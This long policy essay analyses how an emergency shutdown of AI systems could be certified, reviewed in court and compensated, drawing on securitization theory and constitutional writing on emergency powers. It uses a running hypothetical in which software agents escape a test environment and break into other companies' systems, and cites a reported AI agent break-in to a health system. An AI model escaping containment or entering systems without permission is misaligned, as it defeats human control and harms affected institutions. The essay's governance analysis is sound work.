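In the steel and tariff cases, an appeals court suspended the first ruling within a day or so, and the president's order stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided.

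Judges can act within a day. Lawyers for five Venezuelan detainees sued early on Saturday, March 15, 2025, and Judge James Boasberg ordered a halt to deportations under the Alien Enemies Act that evening. By then two planes were already in the air, and the government did not turn them back. The Supreme Court later ruled that the detainees had sued in the wrong place.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer would seek review in the D.C. Circuit, which took 28 days to rule on Anthropic's emergency motion. At the hypothetical rate of $2 million an hour used earlier, a mistaken shutdown that lasted 28 days, plus 12 hours to restore service, would cost about $1.4 billion. Congress could cut that cost to $120 million by requiring a first ruling within 48 hours.

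A judge who rules quickly will have nearly the same uncertain evidence as the certifier. Suppose the shutdown has already begun. If it is a mistake, keeping the order in force for another day costs $48 million. If the emergency is real, lifting the order for a day lets the agents do $240 million of harm. The judge should lift it only if the probability of a real emergency is below about 17 percent. A careful judge would therefore leave most orders in place on the first weekend.

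Many emergency orders will end before any court rules on them, as Lutnick's did. The government often argues that such a case is over once the order ends. Lin rejected a similar argument because nothing guaranteed that officials would not repeat what they had done. Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose his order, so a court might well have let that case continue too.

### Deference, review and compensation

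The usual argument for deference is that officials know more than judges, can act faster and answer to voters. At the May hearing, two judges asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's judgment about risk at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That comparison would favor the government less after an AI shutdown, because hospitals and banks would also lose service.

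Even supporters of deference accept some judicial review. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticized Lin for giving too little weight to the military's uncertainty about a supplier that reserves control over its product, but agreed with her that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security.

The case for review is strongest where a judge does not need to understand the technology. Judges are good at noticing when an official wrote the reasons after the decision or ignored a required step. They are also harder to replace than anyone else who might check a president. But a judge who mistakenly blocked a justified shutdown would let the agents spread.

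It makes sense, then, for judges to defer heavily on whether an emergency exists during the first few days, much less after that, and never on whether the official followed the required steps or gave the real reason. A statute could say that for the first 72 hours a court may overturn the finding only if no honest official could have made it. After that, the government would have to show that an emergency was still likely enough to justify the order. The Canadian rulings on the 2022 protests, issued about two and four years later, show that courts can examine the facts closely once the danger has passed.

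A ruling that comes years later does little for a hospital that lost its records system for a week unless someone pays for the loss. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but that requirement would not reliably cover a shutdown. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to compensate oil companies whose depots in Manila the army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese, and courts mostly rejected similar claims from businesses that closed during the pandemic. The APA doesn't allow damages either. After *Learning Resources*, importers could get their tariff payments back because the government had collected the money, but a shutdown causes lost sales, which leave no payment to refund.

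Congress would therefore have to write compensation into the AI statute. It could compensate hospitals, banks and other customers for any shutdown, whether or not the emergency was real, since they did nothing to cause it. A developer should be paid only if the finding was wrong and the developer's own carelessness had not made the false alarm likely. Otherwise a company with poor records could profit from being hard to check. A promise of payment would also make developers less afraid to report a problem to the government. The money should come from a central fund, because a secretary who had to pay for false alarms out of the department's budget might wait too long to certify a real emergency.

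## What changes when AI is called a national emergency?

Courts and legislatures respond to a finding after it is made, but well before then, politicians and companies argue in public about whether AI is an emergency. Their arguments can affect what a certifier is later willing to find. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. His speech had no legal effect, since only the president can declare a national emergency, but it could make a formal finding easier or harder to reach.

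### How an issue becomes a security issue

Political scientists call this process *securitization*. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the leading figures of what scholars call the Copenhagen School, gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It has three steps:

1. Someone names a threat to the survival of something people value.
2. An audience accepts the claim.
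3. Measures that normal politics would not allow, such as secrecy or rule by decree, become acceptable.

The *securitizing actor* is the person who makes the claim. The *referent object* is the thing under threat, usually a nation but sometimes an economy or all of humanity. The *audience* is whoever has to accept the claim before exceptional measures can go ahead. *Desecuritization* means returning the issue to ordinary debate and law.

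Suppose a town has argued for years about the price of water. One dry June the mayor announces that the town will not survive the summer. The council believes her, and she takes over a farmer's well without the usual hearing. It rains in October, and the council goes back to arguing about prices.

In this account, the mayor doesn't have to be right. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful claim of this kind shows only that people found it persuasive. A certifier's finding, by contrast, makes legal powers available whether or not it persuades anyone.

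### Sanders's speech

According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), Sanders said that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity. He also listed dangers to jobs, privacy, children and democratic institutions, and cited recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email as evidence. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* adds that he mentioned an outage of a classified communications system at the National Security Agency and a break-in to Australia's health care system by an OpenAI agent. The break-in is stronger evidence than the outages, which can have many causes.

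Sanders said in his Senate speech, "I am not an expert," and relied on quotes from people who are. One was the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that Sanders also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and thinks AI could kill everyone.

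Sanders was addressing Congress. A subheading in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* says he called on Trump to act, but every demand the article quotes is directed at Congress. (The "Mr. President" in his speech is how senators address whoever is presiding over the Senate.) He also suggested that the public already agreed with him, citing polls in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their communities and 81 percent thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI. Neither figure shows much support for emergency measures, since people may oppose a data center because of their electricity bills, and those who want more regulation want Congress to pass laws.

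Sanders wanted a law too. He asked for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes his bill, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, let the government break up companies that violated the ban, and send their executives to prison for decades. These measures are severe, but he proposed to pass them through committees and votes. His comparisons were with unsafe toys and with restaurants that health departments close, and the government can act on either without an emergency. In the theory's terms, he made the claim in the first step but did not ask to suspend the rules, which is the third step.

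His timing helped him. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), Dario Amodei had written two days earlier that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams described this as an announcement that Anthropic was "halting development of its most advanced AI models". People who accept a threat because of that description are accepting more than the facts support.

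### Crying wolf

The Cato Institute replied that Sanders could make people less likely to believe a later warning about a real emergency. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a real AI emergency is under way in 5 percent of weeks, and a speaker raises the alarm in 90 percent of those. If the speaker also raises it in 5 percent of the weeks without an emergency, the chance that an alarm is correct is 49 percent. If the speaker raises it in half of the weeks without an emergency, that chance falls to 9 percent.

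That loss of credibility should affect the speaker, though. An official who has learned to discount Sanders has no reason to discount a hospital or an AI safety institute. Cato's worry is more justified for the public, who may remember only that "they" keep announcing AI emergencies.

Cato also compares the speech with earlier technology scares, including Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Y2K is a doubtful example because programmers spent years fixing the fault beforehand, so the warning may be part of the reason so little went wrong. Cato argues more convincingly that precaution can also do harm, and that a pause would stop uses of AI that save lives.

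### The race with China

For Sanders's opponents, the emergency would be falling behind. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), a White House order on AI for science, Trump described "a race for global technology dominance" and called for an effort as urgent as the Manhattan Project. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people across most tasks. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News.

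| | Sanders's speech | The race with China |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | A senator quoting scientists | The White House, advisory commissions, some AI companies |
| Threat | AI that escapes human control | A rival that builds the most powerful AI first |
| Referent object | Humanity | The United States |
| Audience | Congress | Congress, federal agencies and the public |
| Measures | Pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence | Build faster, with fewer rules |

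*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because every choice about rules becomes a question of national survival. Companies also use this argument. Amazon told the government in 2025 that open markets and "technological dynamism" best served the country's security.

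A certifier who accepts the race claim will consider a false alarm more harmful. In the earlier example, where missing an emergency did nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for certifying was 10 percent. If fear of losing the lead makes a false alarm seem five times as harmful as before, the threshold rises to 36 percent. That increase would be hard to justify in the test case, because shutting down one released model for 24 hours would barely affect a race that runs over months and years. The race claim is a stronger argument against a six-month freeze on new models.

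Sometimes both claims support the same policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that requires companies to guard their model weights so that China cannot copy them. This also keeps the weights from terrorists, which protects people everywhere.

### From "artificial" to "super"

Trump's order of September 29, 2026, renamed AI but did not identify any threat. The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their websites, reports and public communications, as far as the law permits, because the term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Trump explained the change the same day by saying, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders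 Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

Hindustan Times describes the change from "AI" to "SI" as an attempt to improve the public's view of AI. If so, it was a kind of desecuritization that replaced a term people had come to associate with lost jobs and high power bills. The new term is an odd choice for that purpose, since it roughly describes what Sanders wants to ban. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, points out that "super intelligence" already means an intellect that greatly exceeds people's in nearly every domain.

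The order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that an existing statute gives "artificial intelligence", which is broad enough to include software that recommends films. It also told the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, by November 28. The danger for a certifier is that the term could end up with two legal meanings. An emergency law that applied to "super intelligence" might cover a film recommender under Trump's definition and possibly no existing system under Sanders's. Congress would do better to describe the behavior that worries it, such as agents entering computers without permission.

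The new vocabulary could also frighten people during an incident. Under the order, officials could announce that "super intelligence" had escaped from a test environment, which would cause far more alarm than announcing that several hundred software agents had escaped.

### What researchers have found

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted how often particular themes appeared in 25 American texts, from executive orders to newspaper articles. The themes seemed to depend heavily on the speaker's job. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which mentioned China 696 times, military themes made up 10.7 percent of the coded passages and regulation 3.3 percent. In President Biden's 2023 AI order, military themes made up 1.6 percent and regulation 20.3 percent. Scientists' statements mostly presented humanity as what needed protection.

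They use this to distinguish a language of *threat*, which has an enemy and calls for exceptional measures, from a language of *risk*, which calls for safety margins and steady supervision. They prefer the language of risk because they think it lasts longer and makes cooperation easier. The sample is small, and counting themes can show how officials talk but not whether anyone believed them. They also considered whether the president's party explained the difference, but had too few texts to tell.

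Research on China shows that a government can use security language to promote AI as well as to control it. Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Local governments, however, have tended to put their own economies first. In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), Zeng finds that the chatbot's success made Chinese leaders anxious about losing the technological race and about political control, and that they responded with rules for generative AI.

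Even the words that governments share may mislead. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which words appear near each other in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The word closest to "safety" was "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China, where *anquan* means both safety and security. These texts concern everyday regulation, so they may not predict how officials would talk in a crisis. Still, if an American certifier warns Beijing of an AI safety emergency, it would be wise to describe what the agents are doing and leave out the term "AI safety emergency".

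### Objections to the theory

Securitization theory is vague about when an audience has accepted a claim. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) lists "publics, legislatures, or relevant stakeholders" as possible audiences, but these can disagree. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end Trump's border emergency, and he kept it going with a veto. Just over a third of one house was enough to sustain the veto, so whether the audience accepted his claim depends on whether the audience was that minority or Congress as a whole. Buzan and colleagues say a claim is accepted when there is enough agreement to make emergency measures possible, even if nobody takes them. That is hard to measure, but a law can specify who must accept the claim and by when, for example by making a finding lapse unless Congress confirms it by a set date.

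Persuasion may also matter less than the theory implies. The June order against Anthropic took two models offline before the public had heard any argument for it.

A second objection is that the theory treats talk of security as suspect even when the threat is real. Wæver did see security as generally a failure to handle an issue through normal politics, so a reader could conclude that the mayor in a real drought had done something underhanded. Defenders reply that the theory takes no position on whether a threat exists and is only a warning about what a claim about survival allows people to do. Holm and Dreyer's *Transformative securitization* argues that some people who name an existential threat want to change the political order, while others want to preserve it. Sanders fits the first description, since he wants to take power from a few companies. But a would-be autocrat also wants to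 change the political order, so that aim does not guarantee good intentions.

The third objection is the most serious for a certifier because the theory can explain how a claim succeeded but provides no basis for deciding whether to accept it. The political theorist Rita Floyd has tried to fill this gap by arguing that treating an issue as a security matter is justified only if the threat objectively exists, the thing under threat deserves protection, and the response suits the threat. These are reasonable conditions, but a certifier on Friday evening doesn't know whether the threat exists, so the decision still depends on probabilities and harms.

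### Pressure on the certifier

A public claim of emergency can make an official more or less likely to certify one. An official who fears blame for doing nothing will certify on weaker evidence. One whose opponent made the claim may demand stronger evidence to avoid conceding the point, as Trump might after Sanders's speech.

An AI safety institute could help in three ways. First, its staff could test claims of an emergency before accepting them, which would make it the hardest audience to persuade. In June, officials cited a "national security threat" to Anthropic without giving details, and an institute with the right to check would have asked for them. Second, it could warn of a danger when the president stays silent. If it had campaigned for a pause, though, it would look like a party to the dispute, so it is safer for it to publish estimates and leave the demands to politicians. Third,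 it could say that the evidence does not support an alarm, or that an emergency is over. CAISI can't publicly do any of this while the administration stops it from publishing its assessments.

In the test case, suppose an engineer at the developer messages a senator at 6:20 pm, and the senator announces a national AI emergency online at 6:45. The announcement gives no one new legal powers, but two hospitals immediately disconnect the model without a backup. A presidential adviser says on television that a shutdown would give China the lead.

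At 7 pm, CAISI's duty officer, who in this version is free to publish, posts a short notice that agents have entered other companies' systems and that it is not yet clear whether they are still active. The officer tells hospitals to get their backups ready and wait for the next notice at 8. The officer does not count the senator's post as evidence, because it came from inside the same company as the 6 pm call. When two of the affected companies confirm that the agents are still active, the officer sends the homeland security secretary the same estimate as if the senator had never posted. On Sunday, once the agents are contained, CAISI publishes that too.

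## Should the certifier also hold the emergency powers?

In the last example, CAISI's duty officer estimated the danger and left the order to the homeland security secretary. American law usually gives both jobs to one person. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president decides that an emergency exists and then uses the powers, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary do the same. Constitutional writers have long disagreed about whether this is wise. They were writing about wars, revolts and terrorism, so we can only infer how their arguments apply to AI and to a technical finding that few people can check.

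### The consuls could not name themselves

The Roman Republic separated the power to declare an emergency from the emergency powers themselves, as Ackerman (2004) describes in *The Emergency Constitution*. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, who led the government for a year at a time, to appoint a dictator. Neither consul could appoint himself. The dictator could put people to death, but he depended on the Senate for money, could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war, and had to leave within six months. About ninety men held the post over three centuries, and by Ackerman's account none overstayed.

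A consul who appointed a dictator gave up some of his own authority, so he had a reason to refuse unless the danger was serious. That discouraged consuls from appointing dictators on a pretext, but it probably also meant that some emergencies were missed. The system ended when the man who wanted the powers could control the people who granted them. *Kriisihallinnon poliittinen teoria*, a Finnish work on crisis government, dates the regular dictatorships to 501–202 BC. No one held the office again until 82 BC, when Sulla won a civil war and the Senate made him dictator with no time limit. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

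Even in the early Republic, the arrangement did not ensure that the facts were right. The Yale Review's *What Is An Emergency?* notes that the historian Livy's model dictator was Cincinnatus, whom the Romans chose to put down a rebellion led by Maelius. In Livy's account, Maelius was a rich merchant who gave grain to the poor during a famine. The official in charge of the public grain supply, who had found much less, told the Senate that Maelius was storing weapons and plotting to become king. A consul appointed Cincinnatus, a member of his own clan, as dictator, and the next day Cincinnatus's deputy killed Maelius for refusing a summons. Historians doubt much of the story, but if it happened that way, the consul and the dictator both acted on a report from a rival of the accused without checking it.

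### Rossiter's rule

Rossiter's *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) turned the Roman practice into a rule for modern democracies. He studied crises in Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and concluded that a government must be able to take dictatorial powers when the nation's survival is at risk. He set eleven conditions for doing so safely. One is that whoever will hold the powers should never be the one to decide that the country needs them, and another is that the holder should not decide when they end. Rossiter accepted an exception for Abraham Lincoln, who gave himself emergency powers in 1861, because he thought Lincoln had no alternative.

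The rule removes one source of bias, because a president's gain from the powers doesn't affect the decision if somebody else certifies. But the other certifier may have a different bias. An AI safety institute that expected blame for a missed emergency, but not for a hospital closed unnecessarily, might count only half the harm of a false alarm. In the earlier example, where a missed emergency did nine times as much harm as a false alarm, that would lower the institute's threshold for certifying from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

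*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino 2004) uses the Roman case to draw a general distinction between the authority to declare an emergency and the authority to use emergency powers. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, about 90 percent of constitutions have emergency provisions, which specify who declares an emergency and who gains which powers. Ferejohn and Pasquino point out that established democracies now seldom use these provisions. Their legislatures instead pass ordinary statutes that temporarily give the executive special powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would be such a statute, and Congress would not have to give both jobs to the same official.

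Germany's Weimar Republic shows how a formal separation can fail. Article 48 of its constitution let the president take emergency measures, which the Reichstag, the parliament, could revoke. When the Reichstag revoked President Paul von Hindenburg's budget decree in July 1930, he dissolved it and issued the decree again. On February 28, 1933, the day after a fire gutted the Reichstag building, he signed a decree suspending civil liberties. Hitler's cabinet, which would use the powers, had drafted the decree. Hindenburg was formally a separate certifier, but he relied on the cabinet's claim that the fire was the start of a communist uprising. A separate certifier provides little protection if it has no evidence of its own.

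### Schmitt's challenge

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in May 1933, thought that dividing the decision was self-deception. In *Dictatorship* (1926), Schmitt defined a dictatorship as the use of state power without legal constraints to overcome an abnormal situation, such as a war or civil unrest. A dictator in this sense suspends the law in order to bring back normal conditions, as the Roman dictators did. Schmitt had made a more radical claim in *Political Theology* (1922), which opens by defining the sovereign as "he who decides on the exception". His argument runs roughly as follows:

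1. Legal rules presuppose normal conditions.
2. Nobody can describe in advance every situation that would threaten the state's existence.
3. A constitution can therefore say, at most, who may act in such a situation.
4. That person decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it.
5. Whoever has this power is sovereign, and dividing it among institutions that check one another only hides the question of who that is.

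The first three steps are largely right. A law can describe some AI emergencies, such as the theft of a model's weights, but no list would be complete. The fourth step doesn't follow from them. Nobody can list every way of being careless either, yet the law of negligence doesn't leave that judgment to one unchecked person. A jury decides whether someone was careless, a judge instructs the jury, and another court can order a new trial. Applying an open-ended concept takes judgment, but several people can exercise it, together or in turn.

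In 1787, Alexander Hamilton started from nearly the same premise, writing in *Federalist* No. 23 that nobody can foresee the extent and variety of national emergencies. He concluded that the government's powers of defense should have no limit, but the Constitution he was defending divided those powers between Congress and the president. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009) treats concentrated power as a standard feature of crisis government and calls the contrast between norm and exception a "blunt" tool for understanding it. The Roman dictator, for example, held highly concentrated power but was still bound by rules.

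Schmitt could reply that a jury has weeks, while in an emergency somebody must have the last word. But whoever has it need not be the only one with a say. South Korea's National Assembly overturned the president's declaration of martial law within hours. If that means the Assembly was sovereign all along, Schmitt's theory only identifies the sovereign afterward and can't help anyone write a law beforehand. He was right that no text can make people obey it, and that institutions can deadlock. But a statute can specify what happens if they disagree, for example that a shutdown lapses after 24 hours.

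When few people can check the finding, everyone else may have to accept one person's account of the logs. That person has then largely made the decision, whoever signs the order. At 6 pm on Friday, that person is one of the developer's engineers, so Schmitt's argument seems to make an engineer sovereign. Schmitt would hardly have accepted this, because he saw the decision as a political act that expertise could not replace. But certification depends partly on expertise, so whoever controls the evidence has some control over the decision.

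### Ackerman's rising majorities

*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides writers on emergencies into legalists, who want the law to govern and limit the response, and extralegalists, who think a serious crisis requires action outside the law. Ackerman is a legalist. He admires the Roman rule but considers it impractical, because voters choose their most experienced politicians to lead, and it would be strange to replace a Winston Churchill just when the country needed him. He therefore leaves the emergency powers with the executive but soon takes away its authority to certify that an emergency exists.

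Under his scheme, the executive can act alone only until the legislature can meet and vote, which should take at most a week if it is in session and two weeks if it isn't. The emergency then ends unless a majority approves it, and each renewal needs a larger majority. In this table, the last column assumes that every member of Congress votes:

| Stage | Vote needed | Smallest group that can end the emergency |
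|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | Nobody in Congress |
| Next two months | Majority | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 175 representatives or 41 senators |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 131 representatives or 31 senators |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 88 representatives or 21 senators |

Ackerman's essay lets an emergency approved by the first majority vote last up to three months, though he wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details". He cares more about the incentives. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has reason to use the powers mildly. Members afraid of looking weak can vote yes at first and no later, when the public is calmer. If the emergency lapses, the majority needed to declare a new one falls just as gradually, so a president can't immediately start again at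 51 percent.

He concedes that the rising majorities would tempt a president to hide embarrassing facts. He would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees and complete, immediate access to documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates for chair, and the majority would pick the one it disliked least. The committees would report to the other members before each vote, in secret if necessary. After the emergency, another opposition-controlled committee would hold an inquest and publish a report within a year.

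Ackerman puts these political checks ahead of legal definitions because a panicked president can always find lawyers to stretch a definition. South Africa's constitution has a basic version of his escalator, in which the National Assembly can first extend an emergency by a simple majority but needs 60 percent for later extensions. Ackerman notes that the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 percent, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own.

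For an AI incident, his timetable is mostly too slow. In the Hugging Face breach, eight and a half days passed between the first theft of files and when OpenAI began stopping its tests, so the episode would have lasted only slightly longer than the first week, when the president acts alone. His committees would be more useful. Their members could not read the logs themselves, but they would have a political motive to hire someone who could and to ask that person to look for mistakes.

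### Tribe and Gudridge's reply

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), Tribe and Gudridge credit the repeated votes in Ackerman's scheme with making what counts as an emergency a practical question that legislators must keep answering. They still reject the scheme, mostly because of how it would work.

Tribe and Gudridge first question the purpose of Ackerman's proposal. Ackerman wants emergency powers mainly to reassure the public after an attack, so that panic does not lead to permanent restrictions on liberty. Tribe and Gudridge reply that people may be right to worry, and that a government that calms them too easily loses a reason to fix the problem. They also doubt that a declaration would calm anyone, because they expect that after a few emergencies that look like false alarms in hindsight, people will see each new one as an empty political exercise, like the color-coded terrorism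 alerts of the time.

They also think officials would find it hard not to call an attack an emergency. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that it wasn't one. Ackerman expects attacks to recur, and Tribe and Gudridge assume one every five years. If each led to a six-month emergency, the country would be in a state of emergency a tenth of the time, which is a lot for something meant to be exceptional.

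Finally, they argue that the government needs narrow powers all the time instead of the scheme's sweeping powers for a few months, because the measures that prevent attacks are often dull and continuous, such as better information sharing. In a companion essay, *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman stresses the danger of a second attack soon after the first, when nobody knows what will happen next. Tribe and Gudridge answer that nearly three years had passed since September 11, 2001, without a second attack on the United States.

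That last argument suits a technical finding, since an AI safety institute with a duty officer and a right to see the logs would have narrow, constant powers. Their point about false alarms is also stronger for AI than for terrorism. Everyone can see whether a bomb went off, but if a shutdown stops the agents before they do much damage, a correct certification may look the same as a mistaken one. One of their main objections matters less here, because Ackerman's emergency would suspend some constitutional protections so that the government could detain people without the usual evidence, whereas Congress could write a shutdown power into ordinary law, subject to ordinary courts.

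### Breaking the law openly

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross proposed that an official who believes a catastrophe requires breaking the law should break it, admit this publicly, and ask the public to approve afterward. Approval could come from a statute that protects the official, a jury that refuses to convict, a pardon or reelection. Without approval, the official may be sued, be prosecuted or lose their job.

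Gross wants to keep emergency exceptions out of the law because when courts stretch the law to permit an emergency measure, the ruling remains as a precedent for the next official. Justice Robert Jackson compared such a precedent to a loaded weapon in his dissent in *Korematsu*, the Japanese American case. An official who openly breaks the law leaves no such precedent. Ackerman objects that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up fear so that the public will approve more of it. Tribe and Gudridge object to any plan for keeping emergencies outside the law, and argue that constitutional law improves when its past mistakes are remembered.

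Under Gross's proposal, one official certifies the emergency and uses the powers alone, and the public later judges whether the danger was real. Suppose the official counts punishment as five times as bad as a false alarm. If the public approves every justified act and punishes every mistaken one, the official acts when the probability of a real emergency is above 40 percent, compared with 10 percent without the threat of punishment. The higher threshold discourages pretexts but leads to more missed emergencies. If people can't check the finding and punish the official for half of the justified acts as well, the threshold rises to 48 percent.

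An openly illegal shutdown order might also fail in practice. A soldier may obey an illegal order out of habit or fear, but an AI developer would consult its lawyers and consider its contracts. If the secretary admitted that the order was illegal, the developer would have no legal duty to obey it, and hospitals that lost service might sue the company for complying.

### Keeping emergencies within the law

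In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), David Dyzenhaus argues that emergencies never justify stepping outside the rule of law. As Poole (2008) explains his position, whatever doesn't fit the rule of law's fundamental principles may count as exceptional and therefore illegitimate. Dyzenhaus warns against legal black holes, where no law controls officials. He considers grey holes worse, because their legal limits are so weak that officials can do as they please, yet still make officials' conduct look lawful.

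He wants legislatures, officials and judges to design new ways to control emergency decisions. He saw some promise in Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which hears appeals from people whom the government wants to deport as threats to national security. Its panels have usually combined judges with a member experienced in security work. Security-cleared lawyers can examine the secret evidence on behalf of the person facing deportation, but afterward they generally may not discuss the case with that person.

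On Dyzenhaus's view, it probably matters less whether the same person certifies the emergency and uses the powers than whether someone competent can examine the reasons. If a judge can't read an agent's logs and accepts the secretary's account, the review is a grey hole, because the shutdown looks lawful although nobody has tested the claim behind it. A British-style commission for AI could pair a judge with a technical expert and let a security-cleared lawyer argue for the hospitals. But the commission can also become a grey hole if the technical member relies on the same logs and the other members defer to them.

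### Posner and Vermeule's defense of the executive

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that nearly all of these schemes rely too much on law, and they argue this mainly in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They start from the fact that an emergency is new, uncertain and urgent. The executive has the intelligence reports and the staff, and it can act quickly and in secret. Judges and legislators know less and act more slowly. The executive will make mistakes, but Posner and Vermeule see no reason to think that review by people who know less would reduce them.

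Suppose the secretary's findings are right 80 percent of the time, a judge's would be right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the secretary is right about 73 percent of the time, so letting the judge overrule the secretary would make the results worse.

Posner and Vermeule also argue that officials may panic in an emergency, but so may judges and legislators, who live through the same events, and that fear can prompt useful action. They find little evidence for critics' claim that each emergency leaves the government with more power than before. They think fear of dictatorship in the United States is overblown, partly because rich democracies have rarely collapsed.

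They agree that a president needs restraint but expect it to come from politics. They think the laws Congress passed in the 1970s to control presidents, including the National Emergencies Act, have mostly failed, while elections, party politics and public opinion still constrain the White House. A president also needs people to believe him, and one with good motives can show them by accepting limits that a dishonest president would avoid, such as appointing political opponents or letting an independent commission investigate. Roosevelt did something like this in 1940, when he chose two Republicans to run the War and Navy departments. Ferejohn and Hills (2012), in *Blank Checks, Insufficient Balances*, describe growing support among scholars for giving presidents broad power to act without Congress, given the size of the country's problems and the way its institutions divide power.

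This argument is partly persuasive. The record of the National Emergencies Act supports its claim that legal limits are weak, and judges probably shouldn't second-guess a technical finding on the first evening. But the argument depends on the executive knowing more than anyone else, and in an AI incident it usually doesn't. A president who hears of a missile launch relies on government radar, whereas in the test case the developer holds almost all of the evidence and the government has to ask for it.

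Officials within the executive also differ in how much they know. CAISI may understand the logs much better than the secretary does, and the secretary better than the president. If CAISI were right 80 percent of the time and the secretary 60 percent, the example would favor CAISI whenever they disagreed. The argument that the best-informed person should decide would then support having CAISI, rather than the official who holds the powers, make the factual part of the finding. It doesn't show that CAISI should also order the shutdown, because the secretary is better placed to learn which hospitals can manage without the model.

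Political restraint is also weakest when few people can check a finding, because the president would face little political penalty for a false claim that nobody could expose. Posner and Vermeule could fairly reply that a legal check has the same problem, since courts and Congress would also lack evidence. That reply applies to any check that relies on the government's account, but less to one with its own access to the logs.

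Posner and Vermeule's idea about credibility may be the part of their work most useful for AI. A president who wanted people to believe a finding they couldn't check could promise to publish CAISI's estimate before using any emergency powers, and to explain any disagreement with it. The promise would constrain a dishonest president much more than an honest one. In June 2026 the administration did the opposite when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. By Posner and Vermeule's reasoning, that should make people less willing to trust the president's word in an AI emergency.
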